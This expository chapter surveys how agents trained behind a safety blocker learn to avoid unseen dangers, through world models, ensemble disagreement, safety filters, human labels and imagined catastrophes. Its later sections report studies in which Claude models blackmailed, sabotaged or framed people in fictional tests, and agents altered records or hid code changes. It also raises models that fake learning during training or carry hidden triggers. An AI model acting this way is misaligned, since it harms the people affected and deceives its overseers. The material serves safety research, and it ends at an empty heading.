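To avoid the drop by using a world model, the corridor agent has to both predict that "right" leads from cell 3 into cell 4 and recognize cell 4 as bad. Either step can fail while the other succeeds.

Whether the first step succeeds depends partly on which action the program stores. If it stores the executed action, the model will probably extend the pattern from cells 0 to 2 and correctly predict that "right" leads from cell 3 to cell 4. If it stores the proposed action, the data show the agent staying put whenever it tries "right" in cell 3, so the model learns that there is a wall and still predicts one after the blocker is gone. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* by storing both actions, the executed one for training the model and the proposed one for training the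 policy.

Even then, the second step can fail if the model also extends the pattern of rewards. A designer can handle this step with a rule that cell 4 is fatal, but the rule has no effect if the model predicts a wall, because no simulated run will reach cell 4.

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had to avoid two regions. The training data never showed the car inside one of them. When the model simulated a drive into that region, it predicted that the car would jump back out to a safe place. Each predicted state resembled the training data, but the jump between them was impossible.

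### How planners find a model's errors

Suppose the corridor agent starts in cell 0 and plans with a model that extends both patterns, so that "right" always adds one to the cell number and the reward always equals the cell number. No run in its data ended in a fall, so the model also predicts cells 5, 6 and so on, which do not exist. The table compares two plans, without discounting.

| Length of plan | Go to cell 3 and stay | Keep going right, predicted | Keep going right, actual |
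|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 steps | 9 | 10 | −94 |
| 10 steps | 27 | 55 | −94 |
| 20 steps | 57 | 210 | −94 |

An agent that looks only three steps ahead from cell 0 has no reason to prefer the fatal route. The further ahead it plans, the better the imaginary cells make that route look.

Less tidy errors in the model can also mislead a planner. It compares many action sequences and keeps those with the best predicted outcomes. Some of these sequences are good, but others only look good because the model is wrong about them. Searching longer gives the planner more chances to find sequences that the model overrates.

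Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect on published world models. In the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats. Tian and colleagues executed the plan after every round. The plans solved 56% of the 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30, and only 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. In one failed plan, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

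The predictions did not reveal which plans would fail. In the 61 Wall problems where the researchers could compare a failing plan with an earlier successful one, the failing plan always had the lower predicted cost. Almost all the failing plans also ended in predicted states that were as close to the training data as real images are. Adding a second network that infers the actions from the predicted states, and penalizing plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones, raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%.

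The damage a planner does varies. Of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, six lost at most 8% of the problems they had solved in an earlier round. The bad plans on the Wall task also exploited incorrect position labels in the training data. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner overestimated its return by about 2 points, whatever its search method. The paper attributes this to how the agent learned its values. *Back on Track* (2026) reports that keeping the search close to recorded actions reduces the exploitation of model errors but does not eliminate it.

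Some of a world model's errors need new data to correct. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a model of a robot arm that predicted that cubes would stick to the gripper after it had missed them. The remedy was to run the planner, record its failures and retrain both the model and the planner. On the harder tasks, this raised the success rate from 83.4% to 88.6% for that model and from 66.6% to 84.8% for another. A blocked agent cannot use this remedy at the edge of the forbidden region, because it is stopped before it can record a failure.

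*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the reverse of their true order. The paper proves that, on large sets of policies, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or rates them all equally. A model that misses only some of the differences between policies must therefore reverse others.

The reversal may be too small to matter, so the paper also asks how far ahead an agent can plan before a large one becomes possible. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the model's next-state probabilities and the true ones (their total variation distance) over all states and actions. No pair of policies is reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ in both the model and reality as long as

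$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\leq\;\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The left side is the effective planning horizon in steps. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and an error of 1%, the limit is 7.8 steps, or a discount of 0.87. With an error of 100%, it is 1.5 steps, or a discount of 0.33. A blocked agent can measure its model's error on permitted actions, but $\delta$ also covers the entry action, where the error could be 100%. Without further assumptions, the theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing about planning near a forbidden region.

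### What has to carry over from safe places

The best case for world models depends on those further assumptions. The chemists whom Saunders and colleagues mention can judge an untested compound because it contains the same groups of atoms as familiar ones. They can predict from those groups how the compound will react, and they know from earlier poisonings that the result would be harmful.

A robot could reason in the same way about a cliff. Suppose its blocker allows it to step off ledges up to 20 centimeters high. In each short fall, its speed increases by about 1 meter per second every tenth of a second, and from the highest ledge it lands at about 2 meters per second. A model that has learned this rule can apply it repeatedly to a 10-meter cliff and predict a fall of 1.4 seconds and an impact at 14 meters per second, even though the robot has never fallen that far. If the designer specifies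 that impacts above 5 meters per second break the robot, the robot will stay away from the edge.

This works because the same law governs the short falls and the long one, and the model describes both in terms of height and speed, which varied enough in training for it to learn the law. The robot can also see how deep the drop is before it steps off, and the harm depends on impact speed, which the model already predicts. If the danger at the bottom were deep water instead of a hard landing, an equally accurate prediction of the fall would not reveal it.

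The corridor agent has none of this, because its only input is a cell number, and a floor can end at any number. A camera would help. If the agent could see a hole from cell 3 in one world and a prize from the same cell in the other, the two corridors would no longer produce identical training histories. The agent would still need experience that connects the sight of a hole with falling, or a designer who provides that connection.

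The shared law must also hold at every step of the simulated run. A rule that is accurate on a dry floor will predict that a robot can stop on ice, and a planner using that rule will choose actions that depend on grip the ice doesn't provide.

### Disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity

A single model's predictions don't show whether a state is unfamiliar, so many designers compare several models, as Kidambi and colleagues do in MOReL. The models in such an *ensemble* make similar predictions in familiar states because the training data constrain them there. Their predictions tend to differ more in states the data don't cover, so the size of the disagreement is used to measure how unfamiliar a state is.

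It is an incomplete measure of error, as an identity shows. If $K$ models predict $f_1,\dots,f_K$ for a quantity whose true value is $y$, and $\bar f$ is their average, then

$$\frac1K\sum_k (f_k-y)^2=(\bar f-y)^2+\frac1K\sum_k (f_k-\bar f)^2.$$

The left side is the models' average squared error. The last term is their disagreement, which an agent can compute without knowing $y$. The remaining term is the square of the error they share. If three models predict rewards of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 for cell 4, their disagreement is 0.007 and the square of their shared error is 10,816.

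Seo and colleagues have each model predict a range of outcomes instead of a single one, so that randomness in the outcomes doesn't count as disagreement. They measure the uncertainty of the pooled prediction and subtract the average uncertainty of the individual models. The difference is zero when all the models predict the same wide range and large when each confidently predicts something different.

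### Counting unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues use this measure in a safety filter that covers both steps. A world model predicts the next latent state, and a classifier trained on labeled recordings decides whether that state is a failure. The filter combines the classifier's output $\ell(z)$, which is negative for a failure, with the disagreement $u$:

$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\}.$$

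Here $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The result is negative if the classifier predicts a failure or if $u$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. A backup policy learns to keep this value from becoming negative by practicing in the world model. In operation, the filter switches to the backup policy when the proposed action would lead to a state from which even that policy could not avoid failure.

The threshold comes from recordings held out of training. In the car experiments, the researchers set it so that at least 95% of new runs of the same kind would stay below it for at least 95% of their steps. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not guarantee that an unfamiliar situation will trigger an alarm.

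In one experiment, the car had to avoid a circular obstacle. The training data contained 1,000 expert runs that never entered the obstacle or any state from which a collision was unavoidable, plus a varying number of random runs. The table gives the *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of a filter's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states. Guessing scores 0.50.

| Random runs added | Failure states in the data | Accuracy ignoring disagreement | Accuracy using disagreement |
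|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 6.7% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The top row corresponds to training behind a perfect blocker. With no failures in the data, the ordinary filter was no better than guessing, while the filter that used disagreement classified most states correctly. Once the data contained plenty of failures, using disagreement did not improve the filter.

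The filter in the top row had learned only that the obstacle was unfamiliar, so it would have kept the car away from a prize there too. The area outside the map was also unfamiliar but harmless. Seo and colleagues switched off the disagreement penalty there to keep the filter from becoming too cautious, which they could do only because they already knew which unfamiliar places were safe.

Another car experiment, again without failures in training, compared ways of detecting unfamiliarity. Using disagreement about what an action would do gave a balanced accuracy of 0.94, and the backup policy kept the car safe in 96.7% of runs. Checking only whether the predicted state looked unfamiliar gave 0.78 and 64%. This check can miss unfamiliar actions because a model can predict a familiar-looking state for them, as with the car that jumped to safety.

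Results were weaker on harder tasks. In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one.

| Filter | Failures in training? | Runs that failed | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41% | 1% |
| Disagreement, successful runs only | no | 28% | 1% |
| Classifier only | yes | 30% | 1% |
| Classifier and disagreement | yes | 20% | 8% |

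The filter trained without failures prevented about a third of the accidents, compared with half for the filter that had both sources of information. The first filter also learned from half as many recordings, so the missing failures may not account for the whole difference.

Seo and colleagues also trained the filter for a real robot playing Jenga, using 720 recordings, 90 of them failures. They then replayed 50 sequences of movements that had previously toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with the full filter and in 82% with a version that ignored disagreement. They do not claim that the filter guarantees safety, and they note that a model can be wrong even about transitions that count as familiar.

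### Letting the familiar region grow

Dyna-SAuR, a method by Eisele and colleagues, uses a filter that also avoids both failures and unfamiliar states but becomes less restrictive as the agent learns. Its world model consists of seven networks. The filter trains entirely in simulated runs, earning 1 point for each step that is both safe and familiar and losing 100 points for leaving that region. The agent then explores the real task with the filter in place and collects data near the edge of the familiar region. These data improve the model, so the next filter can allow more.

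In one test task, the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart while driving to a goal near the end of the track. An attempt fails if the cart leaves the track or the pole tilts more than about 24 degrees. The Dyna-SAuR agent failed at most once in each of ten training runs. On this task and on a simulated two-legged walker, Dyna-SAuR reduced failures at least a hundredfold compared with the other methods.

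The researchers define which states are failures, so Dyna-SAuR's model only has to predict whether the cart and pole will reach them. Eisele and colleagues trained the first model on 30,000 steps for the cart and four million for the walker, which they collected with other controllers and without safety constraints, so the data could include failures. The method therefore shows how to expand safely from existing data, but not that a model can learn about a failure from safe data alone.

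The cart experiment provides good evidence that a model can be accurate beyond the states it classifies as familiar. Eisele and colleagues compared their models' predictions with the simulator on a grid of states that extended to the failure limits. All the predictions were accurate to within 0.01 in the familiar region and in a considerably larger region around it. A pole obeys the same physical law at 25 degrees as at 23, and the limit between them is a number the researchers chose. A blocker that stops the agent at such a limit therefore withholds little information from the model, but a blocker at a cliff leaves the model without data on where the floor ends.

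### When every model makes the same mistake

Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't reveal an error that all its members share. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested this with a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. Three models predicted the next step from recent camera images, the pusher's velocity and the action. Partway through a run, the researchers changed the simulation and measured how the models' errors and disagreement changed.

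When the floor became slippery and the block slid on instead of stopping, the error in its predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal value, while the disagreement fell to 0.77 times normal. An alarm set to go off by mistake in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which didn't affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

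Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to the models not learning to use the block's response to earlier pushes, which is where a change in friction shows up. The models had access to the block's position, but they all continued to predict motion on the usual floor, so their predictions agreed. Khan and Šiljak do not expect a more varied ensemble to help, because its members would not use the block's response either. The study used only three lightly trained models and one task, but the researchers confirmed that the published, fully trained model has the same flaw.

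A blocked agent's models may likewise all predict that "stay" will hold it in place on an icy slope beyond the edge. In Khan and Šiljak's test, comparing each prediction with what happened revealed the slippery floor, but an agent can make that comparison only after taking the step, which is too late on the ice.

Disagreement between the models was a fairly good guide to which one-step predictions were wrong, with a rank correlation of 0.56, but it became almost useless over long simulated runs. Khan and Šiljak cite a possible explanation from Berger and colleagues, who found that simulated runs in another kind of world model drift back towards familiar states, where the models agree, while moving further from what would really happen.

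### Choosing the safe action

An agent that has been accurately warned that a state is dangerous still needs a way to choose what to do there. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, separates detecting danger from choosing a response in simulated household tasks. The robots' policies turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A filter checks the policy's first proposal and, if it looks unsafe, examines 15 alternatives. If every option is unsafe, the filter can lift the arm out of the way. Violations include moving the wrong object by more than 5 millimeters or pressing with more than 200 newtons.

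In the main experiment, the filter's world model was an exact copy of the simulator. The filter didn't need to learn from failures, because the copy predicted outcomes correctly and the written rules identified the bad ones. With this filter, the share of runs without a violation rose by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on the two main groups of benchmarks. For one policy, it rose from 70.5% to 94.0%.

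Bolla then tried critics trained on many failures, using data that labeled all 16 options at each of 46,202 decisions as safe or unsafe. A critic's score was how often it rated an unsafe case as riskier than a safe one, with guessing scoring 0.50. When the cases came from different situations, the critics scored up to 0.864, but so did a critic that saw only the situation and not the proposed action. When the critics ranked options within a single situation, they scored between 0.551 and 0.560. A dynamics model trained on the simulated results of all the options scored only slightly higher, at 0.571.

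Small errors also made the exact model much less useful. When Bolla shifted the model's input object positions by a median of 3.18 millimeters, the filter lost 70% of its benefit on one group of tasks and 34% on another. On the second group, a 10% error in friction harmed the choice of action more than a 9-millimeter error in position.

A filter may not need to rank many options, however. For the policy that Bolla examined most closely, a simpler filter that lifted the arm whenever the first proposal looked unsafe was nearly as safe, though it still used the exact simulator to decide when to lift it.

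Bolla suggests that the critics ranked poorly because they had too few examples of decisions with both safe and unsafe options. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions had both. The corridor agent faces such a decision in cell 3, but behind a perfect blocker it observes only the outcomes of the safe options.

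## Training on simulated and imagined catastrophes

A blocked agent has no record of a disaster, but its designer can invent one. In the corridor, the designer could add one invented line to the agent's data, in which going right from cell 3 leads to cell 4 and a reward of −100. At a discount of 0, the entry for "right" would drop to −100, and the agent would stay in cell 3 after the blocker was removed. The same line would be false in the twin corridor, where cell 4 holds a prize, but it would keep the agent out of cell 4 just as effectively.

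An *imagined catastrophe* is a training example of a disaster that somebody simulated, generated or described and that never happened to the agent. It combines the outcome of an action with the judgement that this outcome is bad, and the two often come from different sources:

| Route | Who or what supplies the outcome | Who or what supplies the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built simulator | Rules that programmers wrote | A reward function that programmers wrote |
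| Simulated runs of a learned model | A world model trained on recorded data | An engineer's definition of unsafe states |
| Human labels on generated scenes | A world model trained on recorded data | A person who watches the scenes |
| Adversarial search | An adversary that plays the part of the environment | A person or another judge |
| Written accounts | An author, often a language model | The same author, following stated principles |

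Christiano's *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016) is an early statement of the idea. It assumes an *oracle*, such as a quality analyst, who can judge whether any sequence of observations and actions is catastrophic. The sequence need not come from a real run, so training can begin before the agent acts in the real world. Once deployed, the agent has no time to consult the oracle, and a single real catastrophe counts as failure.

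### The same lava in new places

In a simulator, an agent can fall into lava as often as it needs to learn to avoid it. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested whether agents trained this way also avoid danger in environments they have never seen. The test was fairly easy because the new environments followed exactly the same rules as the old ones.

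Each environment was a five-by-five grid with one lava cell and one goal. Agents earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for stepping into the lava, and either event ended the run. Deep Q-learning agents trained for a million runs on a fixed set of grids. The researchers then switched off learning and tested the agents on new grids. Even after training on 1,000 grids, agents sometimes walked into the lava, and perfect performance in training did not guarantee that they would avoid it. Seeing the whole grid, rather than only the cells around them, helped agents reach the goal but made little difference to how often they hit the lava.

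These agents trained without a blocker, so they had plenty of experience of lava, but their learning was partly tied to the particular grids they trained on. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents generalized perfectly on similar grids, but only after training on 10,000 of them.

Two changes reduced the accidents significantly, even with few training grids. One was to train nine networks separately and average their Q-values. In one new grid, a single network gave its highest value to stepping into the lava, but the average of the nine did not. The other change was to add a classifier that blocked actions it classified as dangerous. It was trained on every action from the training runs, labeled by whether the action had ended in lava. If it blocked the agent's first choice, the agent tried its next best. With more than 100 training grids, agents with the classifier solved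 fewer new grids than agents without it, possibly because it blocked too many harmless moves.

Kenton and colleagues also tested CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps over lava to reach a coin. They trained five agents on each of four sets of levels, which ranged in size from 10 to 200 levels. Combining the five agents, by majority vote or by averaging their action probabilities, did not significantly reduce falls on new levels. They report no test of the danger classifier in this game. They note that such a classifier recognizes only the last step before an accident, which is of little use when an earlier action has already made the accident unavoidable.

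In CoinRun, a bad jump can take about five steps to end in lava, and the player cannot change course in the air. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the study, suspects that averaging also makes successive actions inconsistent, which matters in a game where the player has momentum.

Disagreement among the five agents' value estimates was still a useful warning. For agents trained on only 10 levels, it improved predictions of a fall one step ahead, though it helped less for falls 10 steps ahead or after training on more levels. Kenton and colleagues suggest using such warnings to call a human. But one step before a fall, the player is usually already in the air, so the human would often be too late.

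### Practicing accidents in a learned model

If no simulator exists, an agent can practice in a world model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) ask the engineer only to define which states count as violations, such as a robot lying on the ground. The algorithm then simulates short runs from recorded states to find which earlier states make a fall unavoidable. If a simulated run reaches a violation, the agent stays there and loses $C$ points at every step from then on.

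The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh whatever the agent can earn before the accident. A car that is going too fast to stop for a pedestrian has not hit anybody yet, and it may still be collecting reward. Suppose that every unavoidable accident happens within $H^*$ steps. At best, a reckless action earns the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps and then loses $C$ forever. At worst, a safe action earns the minimum reward $r_{\min}$ forever. The reckless action is therefore worth less if

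$$\gamma^{H^*}\,(C+r_{\max})>r_{\max}-r_{\min}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 3, as in the corridor's permitted cells, the condition gives these minimum penalties per step:

| Steps until the accident | Discount 0.9 | Discount 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 579 | 1.96 |

The required penalty grows with the delay before the accident because the agent discounts the accident more and has longer to collect reward first. Some of the required penalties are small because the agent keeps receiving the penalty forever.

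The delay also determines how far ahead the agent has to simulate, but in practice nobody knows $H^*$ exactly. A run shorter than $H^*$ steps may end before the accident, while a longer one gives the model's errors more time to build up. Thomas and colleagues used 10 steps, which worked slightly better than 5.

They also prove a guarantee for imperfect models. The model must predict a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the agent must value each action by the worst state in the set. Then, in any state where at least one action has a worst-case value of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ or more, the agent chooses a safe action. Far from the data, the set may have to be so large that no action reaches this value, in which case the theorem does not apply. For the guarantee to cover a blocked agent, its model would have to include the fall among its predictions for an action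 the agent has never carried out.

In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues departed from the theorem by valuing actions by the average prediction, because using the worst prediction made the agents too cautious to explore well. On four simulated robots, their agents earned about as much reward as those trained with earlier safe methods, or more, with a fraction of the violations. The agents still had some real accidents, and the models learned from them.

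### Asking people about scenes that never happened

Some dangers are easy for a person to recognize but hard to define in a program. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, in which a world model generates short scenes and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict the labels, and the agent then plans with both models.

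A person has time to label only a few scenes, so ReQueST searches for informative ones. It looks for scenes where the predictions of several reward models differ, where the predicted reward is very high or very low, or that are unlike any the person has labeled. Showing the person scenes with a high predicted reward can expose a mistake before the agent acts on it. For example, if the reward model predicts a high reward for driving off a cliff, the person sees the drive and corrects the prediction.

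In one test, the agent moved around a square with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. During training it started at the lower left and rarely came near the trap. Reward models trained on its real movements wrongly generalized that moving up and to the right was good, even past the goal. Agents using these reward models failed 75% of the time when they started at the upper right. ReQueST's reward model correctly identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

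The labels in this test came from a program that knew the true map, so they were free of human error. ReQueST also had to generate unrealistic scenes, because Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that realistic scenes alone would not reveal the trap. It could place the agent anywhere in the square, including spots the agent was unlikely to reach from its usual start. In a car-racing game, however, realistic scenes worked best. Reddy and colleagues note that people can find unrealistic scenes hard to interpret.

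*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with real people. The agent had to collect three apples on a platform without falling off, using only camera images. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the platform to provide data for the world model. One contractor then spent 10 hours watching 700 generated clips and drawing a curve to score each moment.

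An ordinary reinforcement learner collected all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved between 3 and 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them slips by the contractors as they explored. The finished agent made few mistakes but typically collected only two apples.

One variant closely resembles training behind a blocker. Rahtz and colleagues deleted every recording that contained a fall, retrained the world model and collected new scores. The new agent was about as safe as the original. Its models had never received a real example of a fall, but the contractor had been told to give the lowest score as soon as the agent came too close to the edge. The safe recordings contained plenty of views from near the edge, so the reward model could still learn to give low scores there.

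In some tasks, the change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, and suggest practicing with plastic cups and hoping that the model generalizes. They also chose the reward model's settings by checking how well agents performed in the actual task environment, and a real robot could not count on that help.

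### Searching for failures

Because a person can judge only the scenes they are shown, Christiano's procedure for making an agent safe starts by searching through all possible environments. It runs the agent in each one and shows the result to the oracle. If the oracle finds a catastrophe, the procedure adds that run to the training data with a reward of −1 and restarts the search. The process eventually ends because a competent learner needs only a limited number of such examples to learn a policy that avoids catastrophe.

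Searching every possible sequence of observations is impractical. An environment that can present any of 10 observations at each of 20 steps allows $10^{20}$ sequences. Christiano proposes replacing the full search with an adversary, a second learner that acts as the environment and earns a point whenever the agent causes a catastrophe. Before each real run, the agent must complete a fixed number of games against the adversary without a catastrophe. Christiano does not expect this to be enough on its own.

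Robot researchers now use such adversaries, as in *Turning Safety into Competence*, but an adversary's power must be limited. A commenter on Christiano's post points out that the proposal assumes some policy can avoid catastrophe whatever the environment does. If the oracle evaluates only outcomes, the adversary can always produce a catastrophe, for example by simulating an earthquake. The oracle therefore has to evaluate whether the agent made a bad decision. Christiano also wants it to ignore situations too implausible for anyone to expect the agent to handle.

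### Written accounts of high-stakes situations

For a language model, a written description can serve as an imagined catastrophe. Developers can teach a model about blackmail without letting it blackmail anyone, by having it read about an AI that is tempted to do so. Most of the stories in recent experiments end well, so the model learns about the danger from a character who avoids it.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. For some models, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic stories, articles and papers in which an AI behaves well or badly in a high-stakes situation. The researchers then described such situations to the models and offered two actions, one of which was *misaligned*, meaning it served goals such as avoiding shutdown or gaining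 power. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The synthetic texts covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but the researchers wrote none for the second set.

| Text the model read | Questions with matching texts | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Accounts of AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
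| Accounts of AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI is similar to using a blocker, since the training data then contains almost nothing about AIs in dangerous situations. This filtering helped, but much less than adding good examples. Tice and colleagues note that the added examples often show an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it, whereas a model trained on the filtered text probably hasn't learned about such considerations.

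The effect lasted through the usual later instruction training. When a prompt asked for good behavior, the model that had read the good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But random choices would be misaligned 50% of the time, so the original 45% may partly reflect a small model's failure to understand the questions. Picking an answer is also much easier than acting well over a long task. The good examples also did not prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of harmful data makes it misbehave more generally.

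Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied larger models from the AI company Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They put Claude in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the AI declines lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

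Training on a much smaller set of examples, in which a human user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked at least as well, even though these examples looked less like the tests. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Adding a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's written principles, lowered the rate from 19% to about 1%.

### Telling the imagined from the real

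An agent could learn from imagined disasters that only imagined disasters are dangerous. Suppose the corridor agent has a discount of 0 and can tell real records from imagined ones, perhaps because simulated images are blurry. Let $x$ be the cell number and let $m$ be 1 for an imagined record and 0 for a real one. The real records give rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for going right from cells 0, 1 and 2, and one imagined record gives −100 for going right from cell 3. The formula

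$$Q(x,\text{right}) = 1 + x - 104\,m$$

fits all four records exactly. For a real step to the right from cell 3, it predicts 4, so the agent walks into the drop. More imagined falls from cell 3 would not change this, because the formula already fits them.

Adding imagined ordinary moves from cells 0, 1 and 2, with their normal rewards, would help because the formula above would no longer fit the data. A network could then fit all the data by ignoring $m$ and treating cell 3 as special. A flexible network could still learn that cell 3 is dangerous only when $m$ is 1, so the extra records make the mistake less likely without ruling it out. The simulated runs of Thomas and colleagues start from real states and contain ordinary steps as well as accidents.

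ReQueST avoids this problem differently. In Rahtz and colleagues' version, the reward model sees only generated images, both in training and when the agent plans, so it never has to generalize to real ones. But the world model then has to generate the right scenes. Theirs sometimes produced apples that appeared and disappeared, and long scenes could degrade into a jumble of colors. In a task where the agent had to avoid touching red blocks, the world model put blocks in arbitrary places if the first image showed none.

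Language models provide some evidence that the separation happens. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models used conversations in which the AI had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this training did not generalize to situations where the model could act on its own. They think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. In one test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

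The model improved faster on the tests when the researchers made its training examples more varied. They wrote a wider range of instructions and added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations, even though the tools were of no use there. Openly fictional material also changed the model's behavior. Training on a large set of documents about the company's principles, combined with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail in the test from 65% to 19%.

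A more capable model might notice that it is in training and only pretend to have learned the lesson. Tice and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it, because their models were too weak to behave this way.

These studies all measured transfer from one artificial setting to another, not from an imagined disaster to a real one. The new places in Kenton and colleagues' tests were simulated, as was the "real" platform in the apple experiment, and the blackmail tests were fictional. Researchers have good reason not to test with real disasters.

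### Disasters nobody thought of

Imagined data may also protect an agent only from the disasters someone included in it. For example, the training on situations similar to the blackmail tests lowered misbehavior on those tests but not on Anthropic's broader measures. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it hides the symptom that would have revealed the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than a later model trained with broader methods.

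*Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports a similar problem with *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. Training on known jailbreaks generalized poorly to new ones, so the researchers switched to synthetic advice and stories like those of Kutasov and colleagues, which illustrate general principles and do not depend on a list of attacks.

Some evidence supports this approach. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well on the blackmail tests as training on 85 million tokens from situations resembling the tests, and better on an older version of the broader measures. The drop from 40% to 6% in Tice and colleagues' experiment was on questions for which nobody had written matching texts, although the same language model had generated these questions and those with matching texts, in the same format. But after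 Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, its later study of many simulated workplaces still found AI agents that altered records or hid changes to code.

Automatic search can find disasters that no person listed. ReQueST, for example, found the trap in the corner without anyone suggesting it. An adversary can still miss a failure if the situation that triggers it is too hard to construct. *Low vs high stakes alignment* describes an AI that turns harmful only when it receives the solution to a logic puzzle that nobody can solve. Christiano's proposed remedy, *relaxed adversarial training*, gives the adversary a point for a *pseudo-input*, which can describe the situation without constructing it. Designers could then train the AI not to act on the solution, even if they can't solve the puzzle themselves. According to the notes, however, the AI may not be able to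 win even this version of the game.

A judge still has to recognize any disaster the search finds. Rahtz and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that humans can do this for present tasks, but perhaps not for future AI systems, which might tamper with their own rewards in ways no human would notice. Christiano suggests combining humans and AI systems into a judge more competent than the agent being trained. Such a judge would also need a reliable way to find out what the agent knows about its own actions.

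## Conditions and tests for reliable avoidance

To stay out of a forbidden region, an agent only needs to rank its options correctly at the region's edge, even if its values for the states inside are inaccurate.

### The closed boundary

Suppose that in every permitted state $s$, the agent gives each entry action $e$ a lower value than some permitted action:

$$Q(s,e) < \max_{a\ \text{permitted in}\ s} Q(s,a).$$

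If the agent starts in a permitted state and always takes its highest-valued action, it never enters the region. Its first action can't be an entry action, because a permitted action has a higher value. The agent therefore lands in another permitted state, where the same reasoning applies.

In the corridor, at a discount of 0, avoidance requires only that the agent value "right" in cell 3 below 3. A Q-learner's table could value every action in cell 4 at a million without changing this, because an agent that never takes the step never uses those entries in an update. But an agent that plans with a world model calculates the value of "right" from what it predicts in cell 4, so a wrong prediction about that cell can lead the agent to enter it.

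Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a formal version for deterministic worlds. They start from the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which some course of action avoids failure forever. An optimal agent stays in the kernel if the best result of leaving is worse than the worst result of remaining:

$$R_{\text{out}} + \gamma \sup V_{\text{out}} \;<\; R_{\text{in}} + \gamma \inf V_{\text{in}}.$$

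$R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for any step that leaves the kernel or starts outside it, and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for any step that stays inside. The other two terms are the highest value of any state outside and the lowest value of any state inside. In the corridor at a discount of 0.9, leaving is worth −100 and staying is worth at least $0 + 0.9 \times 27.1 = 24.4$, so the true values meet the condition. The theorem doesn't account for approximation errors, so it doesn't show that a blocked learner will learn the true values.

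### How the boundary opens

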